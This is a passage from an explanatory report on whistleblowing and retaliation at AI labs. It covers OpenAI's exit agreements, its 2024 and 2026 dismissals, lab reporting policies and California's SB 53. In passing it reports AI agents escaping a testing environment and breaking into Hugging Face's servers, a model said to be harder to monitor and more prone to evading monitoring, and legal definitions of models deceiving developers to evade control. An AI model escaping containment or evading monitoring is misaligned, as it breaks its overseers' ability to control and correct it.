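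OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his "leak" was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback more than six months earlier, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential about the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can, by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for his team's work.

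He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He said the company told him explicitly that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him over the memo.

OpenAI denies that the memo played a part. A spokesperson said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times story that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

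Aschenbrenner does not dispute that he shared the document, so the disagreement is mainly about whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone. In his favour, he says that he had been promoted a few months earlier and that colleagues often shared safety ideas with outside researchers. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how it treated other people who shared similar documents.

Aschenbrenner's quarrel with the company also went beyond the memo. After the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter that led to Altman's return. Before OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a company lawyer asked him what he had been doing during those events and whether his team was loyal to the company. OpenAI may simply have wanted to get rid of someone it saw as being on the wrong side. Aschenbrenner said it would have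 been reasonable for the company to part ways with him openly over their disagreements.

The formal warning is harder to defend than the dismissal, if his account of it is accurate. A board oversees the executives, so it is the obvious place to take a concern that they have heard and not resolved. Patel suggested that a defender of OpenAI might say the employee had gone outside the regular chain of command, but fear of doing that kept Rodney Rocha from sending his email during Columbia's flight.

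It is hard to say whether Aschenbrenner was right about security. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. The theft shows that an outsider could get some of OpenAI's secrets, but it does not show that a foreign government could steal a model.

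The New York Times story presents the memo as a response to this hack, but OpenAI said it had dealt with the hack before Aschenbrenner joined. He remembers the incident happening a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he may have meant a different incident.

### The exit agreements and Kokotajlo's refusal

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

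Companies often pay departing staff extra for a promise not to criticise them. But most people who signed at OpenAI got only the shares they had already earned. Aschenbrenner's case was closer to the usual practice, because OpenAI fired him just before his first shares would have vested. It still offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed, and he refused.

Piper's later reporting drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. To keep their shares, staff had to sign within 60 days, but in at least two cases OpenAI gave them only seven days to accept the papers it sent. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him he might not be able to take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so these sales were the main way to turn shares into money.

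Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would build AGI responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which meant he could lose his OpenAI shares, and disclosed his refusal in May in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. He said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The shares were about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7–2 million. On those figures, losing them would have left the family with roughly $300,000–350,000. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the fullest timeline.

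So few people had heard of the agreements before partly because of the secrecy clause. It barred people who signed from mentioning the agreement, while those who refused could lose a large amount of money by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo's comment gave journalists a named person who was free to confirm part of the story.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that contained similar provisions. A chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause, so this does not prove that he was lying. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before, and OpenAI announced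 a change only after the article.

By 23 May OpenAI had promised former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. AIWI describes Kokotajlo's shares as forfeited, but under OpenAI's promise he should have kept them.

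AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. This is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because most people who received the message had no need to announce it. Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements, but it began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

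OpenAI's agreements threatened departing employees over any future criticism, accurate or not, so the company did not have to know what they were worried about. Thiokol's treatment of Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, began after he had testified. The agreements were a fairly pure case of deterrence, and they seem to have worked well until someone was willing to risk losing the money.

### The Right to Warn letter

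On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had connections to Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. The seven named signatories were Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only signatory who criticised the industry under his own name while working at one of the two companies.

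They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell governments, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with someone's vested equity.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
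3. Employees should be free to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already mostly met the letter's first request. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also pointed to an anonymous hotline opened a couple of months earlier. The hotline was the company's own, so it did not provide the independent recipient that the signatories wanted.

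The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide when the other processes have failed. An employee who gets a careful answer and still disagrees may feel that the processes have failed. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that people should use an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one existed. But they did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate, or what an employee could do after using it and losing the argument.

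### How much of this can be checked

The signatories made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in a New York Times article about the group was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but they also make it hard to tell whether people can't reveal their evidence or don't have much.

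Later reporting supports the complaint about Bing. According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI and against OpenAI's advice. This suggests the employees were right about the process, though it doesn't show that the test harmed anyone.

Employees made a similar complaint about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In a letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report that the safety team had rushed its tests to meet the launch date. GPT-4o did not cause the kind of catastrophe those tests are meant to prevent, but one safe release is weak evidence that the tests were adequate, just as Discovery's safe landing in 2006 was weak evidence that the foam was harmless.

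Most of what worried Kokotajlo and the other signatories is even harder to check. They feared that companies racing to build AGI might lose control of it, in the worst case causing human extinction. Years without a disaster would not prove them wrong, especially if the letter made companies more careful. These employees may turn out to be right, but it is too early to say that companies punished them for accurate forecasts.

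### Why the law did not cover them

In 2024 most American whistleblower laws protected people who reported that their employer was breaking the law. California's main statute, the most important one for staff at frontier labs, protected only reports of violations, not of serious dangers that broke no law. This was a large gap, because few rules limited what an AI company could build or release.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that users can get its new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. It then fires an employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency. A prosecutor might find that the company had broken some broad criminal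 law, but even lawyers could not be sure of that beforehand, so the employee would be taking a legal risk by reporting.

Congress had already solved this problem for some other workers. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. Nuclear and aviation workers also have their own laws, but there was no such law for AI workers.

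If the law protected every report of danger, a disgruntled employee could give a competitor valuable secrets and call it a warning. Bullock and Arnold favour a bill that protects reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials, provided the danger is substantial and specific. They accept that this would leave out disclosures to journalists and probably fears about highly speculative future harms. The bill would help the employee in their example considerably, but would not protect much of what the open letter's signatories wanted to say in public. In 2025, California passed a law with narrower protections for AI workers.

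### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI's exit agreements may have been illegal, even if the risks that employees wanted to discuss were not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. A letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair asked the agency to enforce those rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

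The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their federal right to payment for whistleblowing, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*. They wanted OpenAI fined for each improper agreement, which could have become expensive with hundreds of agreements. On 1 August Grassley asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint.

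### Anonymous reports in 2025

AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Six involved OpenAI. In April 2025, for instance, insiders said the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

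Insiders who go to journalists don't have to persuade their managers or give up their shares, but they may not stay anonymous for long. According to one of the reports AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read staff messages and emails. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and work out who had seen the leaked information. Companies have legitimate reasons to look for employees who leak trade secrets, but the same search can identify someone who told a journalist about a rushed safety test.

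## Dismissals, resignations and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. According to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the dismissal in February, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

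OpenAI's reason is unrelated to adult mode, so the dispute depends mainly on what happened between Beiermeister and the colleague. Outsiders can't see the file, and it might not settle the dispute even if they could, because managers who are tired of someone's objections may act more quickly on a complaint about that person.

The year's best-known case is harder to interpret. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. At least two of them had jobs that involved discussing sensitive matters with outsiders.

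### The three researchers and METR

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that METR still listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. He also complained that the company was refusing to give members of Congress information they had requested, which made METR's access more valuable.

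Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it.

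On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the security concerns it had raised. OpenAI released the model two days later. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether changes such as "recurrent depth" would make the model harder to oversee. In general, a model with recurrent depth passes its work through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning can happen where nobody can read it. The senator wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring, and asked why the company had deployed it anyway.

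So by the end of the month, OpenAI had an unexplained leak about its newest model, questions from Congress, and several employees in regular contact with outsiders about the subjects involved. The company had a legitimate reason to investigate how staff handled information, but also a reason to want fewer people talking.

### OpenAI's explanation

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

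A week later the researchers published a letter disputing this. OpenAI then gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied that the company had fired them for raising concerns. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's summary of the coverage, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

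On 9 October the company posted its fullest public statement. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a significant breach of trust. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The main charge, mishandling information, stayed the same throughout. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, but such a general charge would have been easy to keep. It covers anything from opening the wrong email to sending a rival the design of a new model.

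Employers often have good reasons to say little publicly about why they fired someone. Details could embarrass the former employee, invite a lawsuit or reveal information the company is trying to protect. OpenAI could still have given each researcher a full explanation in private, and Korbak says he received an explanation only verbally.

### The researchers' accounts

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The researchers gave further details in posts on X.

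| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by accident |
| Balesni | None given in the letter | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work |

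Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Both accounts can be true if the company had several complaints about Korbak and the head of safety mentioned only one. Still, the complaint Korbak remembers concerns the most sensitive part of his work.

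Wang's case is different from the other two. She agrees that she opened an email meant for someone else. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own, and she told the executive within minutes. If so, dismissal seems a very harsh response to an accident that she reported herself. OpenAI's decision would be much easier to understand if the logs show that she opened many such emails or read them at length.

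All three denied being the source for The Information's article and said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That effect is plausible, because rivals are less likely to discuss their designs with a company whose secrets end up in the press. They also mentioned a rumour that someone had shared a memo written for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

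Balesni went further on X, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. Both are in a dispute with their former employer, and the letter claims less than they do. It does not identify a particular warning that OpenAI punished, or say that any of the three had opposed Astra's release.

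### Whether OpenAI punished a warning

OpenAI mostly agreed with the researchers. Korbak and colleagues quote a senior colleague, Jakub, saying publicly that chain-of-thought monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The research leader's memo endorsed their recommendations. OpenAI had also recently publicly supported safety cases, which were Wang's field.

Speaking out in general does not seem to have been enough to get someone fired either. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", meaning deliberate control over the speed of AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the petition, counted 1,224 signatories across the frontier labs in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it too. CNBC reported that all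 three researchers had posted in September about pacing or other safety concerns, but if OpenAI wanted to punish people for such views, it could have targeted hundreds of other employees.

However, signing a petition that the company supports is much safer than helping an outside body investigate the company's worst incident. A company can welcome general concern about AI and still resent an employee who gives an investigator an awkward detail. Retaliating against that employee would not contradict anything OpenAI has said about its views on safety, and the number of petitioners who kept their jobs is weak evidence about whether it would happen.

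The more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI's working habits no longer matched its written rules. The company says the policies were clear. The researchers say the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was developing its policies in real time, and they followed the norms at the time. All of this could be true. Suppose a rule requires staff to get written approval before sending anything to an outsider, but for months everyone has relied on a manager's informal approval. An employee who does the same breaks a clear policy while following normal practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about his own dismissal in 2024.

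A company that searches everyone's messages after a leak will find many small violations. It can then fire only the people whose contacts had become inconvenient, with a valid reason on paper for each. So when a company fires someone for such a violation, it matters a great deal whether colleagues did the same and kept their jobs.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The public evidence consists of the letter, posts on X, OpenAI's statements, the memo it gave to reporters, and news reports built mostly on these. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Better evidence probably exists:

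| Question | Useful records | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak tell METR anything he wasn't allowed to? | His messages, and the rules in force when he sent them | OpenAI; METR has the messages it received |
| Did senior people approve Balesni's contacts with other companies? | Emails and notes from his managers and board members | OpenAI |
| Did Wang open the email by accident? | Access logs, her requests to IT, her message to the executive | OpenAI |
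| Did others do the same and keep their jobs? | Earlier investigations and their outcomes | OpenAI |
| Why did the investigation begin, and who chose its targets? | Messages from before it started | OpenAI |

The last two questions matter most, because whether Korbak broke a rule does not settle whether he suffered retaliation. Even if he followed every rule, his employer could have dismissed him through an honest mistake.

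OpenAI holds nearly all of these records. Its Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to review them and publish a summary, much as General Motors hired Anton Valukas to investigate its ignition switches. A lawsuit might also make some of them public, though a settlement could keep them private. METR could say whether it thought Korbak had told it too much, but it depends on OpenAI for access and may have agreed to keep their exchanges confidential.

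Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review by 11 October. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions, with OpenAI citing its rules and the researchers citing their jobs.

### The effect on outside evaluation

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make its remaining staff less willing to talk to outside evaluators. Someone in Korbak's position, who decides every day how much to tell METR, may now lose their job for saying too much but will probably face no penalty for saying too little, because METR may never learn what it missed. A sensible employee will therefore hold back whenever the rules are unclear, and the evaluator's report will contain less information while looking just as thorough.

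In their letter, the researchers said colleagues were already afraid to speak and work as they had before. Former employees are not neutral, and no survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check the claim. But the fear would be reasonable. Colleagues know that OpenAI fired three people over information handling, but they don't know exactly what the three did, so they can't tell which of their own habits could get them fired.

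A precise explanation would reduce this fear. If OpenAI told its staff, for example, that nobody may send an evaluator unreleased design details without written approval, they would know that everything else was still allowed. The company would lose little unless it wanted staff to be cautious about outsiders in general. Korbak and colleagues asked for such a statement of how employees may work with external safety organisations.

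The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what evaluators can see. On 12 September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Such access would help because evaluators who can look things up depend less on what a nervous liaison is willing to pass on. In its memo, OpenAI agreed with the researchers' request to keep that promise. The first real test will be whether OpenAI lets METR or another evaluator see something it would rather keep private.

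### Resignations

David Robinson also left OpenAI in 2026, but he resigned. In September, an Anthropic employee resigned and then testified. A video that CBS News ran beside *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) described an "Anthropic whistleblower" who was standing by a warning about AI.

Resignations are weaker evidence than dismissals about how a company treats warnings. An employee may resign because managers ignored a concern, because they listened and disagreed, or because the employee now thinks no company should be building such systems. Only the first two involve an internal warning, and none is retaliation unless the company made the job unbearable. People also use "whistleblower" for someone whose first warning was public, so the label doesn't show that an employee raised the concern internally.

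Someone who resigns and testifies can speak without worrying about the next performance review, and lawmakers can ask follow-up questions. But the company loses an informed critic. Without access to new information, that critic may know little after a few months about the model the company is about to release. Unlike most testimony, Korbak's work with METR let outsiders hear about a recent incident from a current employee who believed he had the company's permission to explain it.

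### OpenAI's pauses

That same summer, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed Astra, at considerable expense. This looks like the opposite of punishing a warning, and it would be a useful example if an employee's warning had caused it.

OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to the results of its internal cyber tests, and some of the wider disruption to the Hugging Face incident. Its published accounts do not describe an employee urging managers to stop, or managers changing their minds after wanting to continue. Such conversations may well have taken place, but companies rarely publish them.

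The tests were a warning in a looser sense, because employees had to run them, decide that the results were worrying and report them to people who would find them unwelcome. But these employees had a big advantage over Roger Boisjoly, because OpenAI's rules did not require them to prove that Astra was dangerous. The company had also assigned them the task, which makes it harder for a manager to take the result as a personal challenge.

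The petition is not good evidence of a cause either, because its signatories were asking for a general ability to slow down rather than warning about a particular model. They wanted industry and governments to have the option of buying time, and they stressed the competitive pressure on each company.

OpenAI handled the two known concerns about Astra differently. It delayed the model over its hacking ability until it had added safeguards. If Blumenthal's letter describes OpenAI's position correctly, the company also knew that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. OpenAI may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the second problem was less serious. But the second problem may also be much harder to fix. A company can add safeguards against hackers to a finished model, whereas making a model's reasoning readable again might mean changing how the model works.

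In October the three researchers were still asking OpenAI and its competitors not to go ahead with changes that would make models even less monitorable. OpenAI replied that it agreed about preserving monitorability and was investing significant resources in it. The reply was friendlier than the one Thiokol's engineers got, but it does not commit OpenAI to delaying a model.

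## What lab policies and the law protect

OpenAI lets nearly anyone who works for it report nearly any concern about its AI, and promises not to retaliate. American law protects fewer people and covers fewer concerns, but courts can enforce it. Most other frontier labs keep their reporting policies private.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier lab, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The revised version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), came out on 12 January and is 13 pages long, up from three. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

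OpenAI separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, or creating a health or safety risk at work. People can report it to a manager, HR, the legal or compliance team, or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. A company investigation team then gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations.

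OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers or other people. The danger doesn't have to break a rule or reach a minimum size, and OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring and gaps in its launch process. The company prefers that staff raise concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, Compliance can close the matter. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation.

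The reviewers check how a decision was made, not whether it was right. This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about risk, since a compliance officer can't settle whether a model is safe, and it should also help when a warning has got lost on its way up. But AIWI found no appeal procedure and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagree with the outcome.

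OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include quietly isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some exception like this, because otherwise it could never give a bad review to anyone who had raised a concern. But the exception also gives managers an obvious way to punish people for raising concerns.

Staff can go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. This permission does not cover outside evaluators such as METR, and the company counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who talks to an evaluator is therefore safe only if the company authorised that particular conversation. OpenAI and the three researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree, roughly, about whether it had given such authorisation. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that revealing trade secrets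 remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason.

Employees also probably could not enforce any of these promises. Most American technology companies hire people "at will", so they can dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company explicitly grants them and does not disclaim them in the employment contract.

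### The other labs

When AIWI reviewed the industry in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published one that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' answers to a non-profit's survey in late 2025.

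| Company | Published policy | Covers dangers that break no rule | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported protecting former employees, suppliers and research partners as well as staff and contractors. Both also covered reports of misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators, which OpenAI did not list. xAI covered only reports of legal violations. It said that its lawyers, HR and managers, as well as regulators, could receive reports, but did not list its board.

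All four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators could look into senior managers without anyone's approval. All four also protected reports to regulators. None reported a set remedy, such as compensation or reinstatement, for an employee who suffers retaliation.

Companies can overstate their protections when they describe themselves. OpenAI was asked whether it protected staff who went to outside parties, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, after internal channels had failed. It chose the answer for full protection, then added a note that mentioned only government agencies.

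AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy is the most recent independent assessment of a lab's reporting rules. It found that the new version wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. These figures reflect how the written policy compares with international whistleblowing guidelines, not how well OpenAI investigates reports or whether managers retaliate.

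AIWI thought other companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger, because those companies had not published them. That conclusion seems hasty, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported covering more kinds of concern than OpenAI did. But outsiders can't check their answers, and a company that doesn't publish its policy also prevents outsiders from listing the policy's faults.

AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone doesn't support the warning. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they should make up about 95% of the cases even if going to a regulator is just as risky. AIWI's better argument is a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial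 markets, doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report internally but not to the SEC.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for those with revenue above $500 million a year. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), together with the state's older whistleblower law, divides people at these companies as follows:

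| What the person reports | "Covered" employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53 or another law | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The top row covers more than it used to because SB 53 created new legal requirements. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who tells the state that the company is ignoring its framework is now reporting a violation of the law.

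SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include some thefts of a model and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few who work on catastrophic risk. Employees can't know which reading applies until someone sues and a court rules.

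Specialists have also disagreed about whether SB 53 covers contractors. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, describes it as covering them, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggested that a good lawyer could argue that some are covered. But the legislature wrote "employee" throughout the whistleblower chapter, and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as excluding contractors. A contractor who works full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court that they are an employee, but relying on that would be risky.

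### The catastrophic threshold

To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a risk must be "foreseeable and material". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
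- evade the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The legislature set no minimum probability, so a fairly small chance of an enormous disaster could qualify.

But the definition leaves out some large dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however much damage the attack does. The definition also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. The institute also worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, since it is very hard to estimate the harm a new kind of AI failure might do. An engineer who notices odd behaviour in a model will rarely be able to say whether it endangers 5 people or 500.

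### Reporting channels and court cases under SB 53

Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix it. The Institute for Law & AI says Congress may not count as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. If an employee uses the channel, a manager can no longer keep a problem from the board by failing to pass it on.

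An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone can therefore use it properly and still have no claim if the company finds out who they are and retaliates. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them. AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

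SB 53 divides the burden of proof much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove that it would have acted anyway. Judges can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends, and have to consider whether retaliation would frighten other covered employees. A temporary order could help a lot, because by the time a researcher wins two years later, the model may have been out for a long time. The company can still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the report, so a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals might depend on whether mishandling information counts as unrelated.

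Employees who complained under Sarbanes-Oxley nearly always lost despite that rule, mostly on legal grounds such as working for a subsidiary the law didn't cover. SB 53's definition of a covered employee could likewise matter more than its rules of proof, because an employee outside the definition may never get to argue about the company's motives.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. The company would probably worry more about damages and legal fees from an employee's lawsuit.

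Even if the company doesn't retaliate against the employee, the state may do nothing about the danger. The attorney general can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. Annual summaries of employees' reports are due from January 2027, so the public can't yet see how many people have used the law.

### How the bill changed

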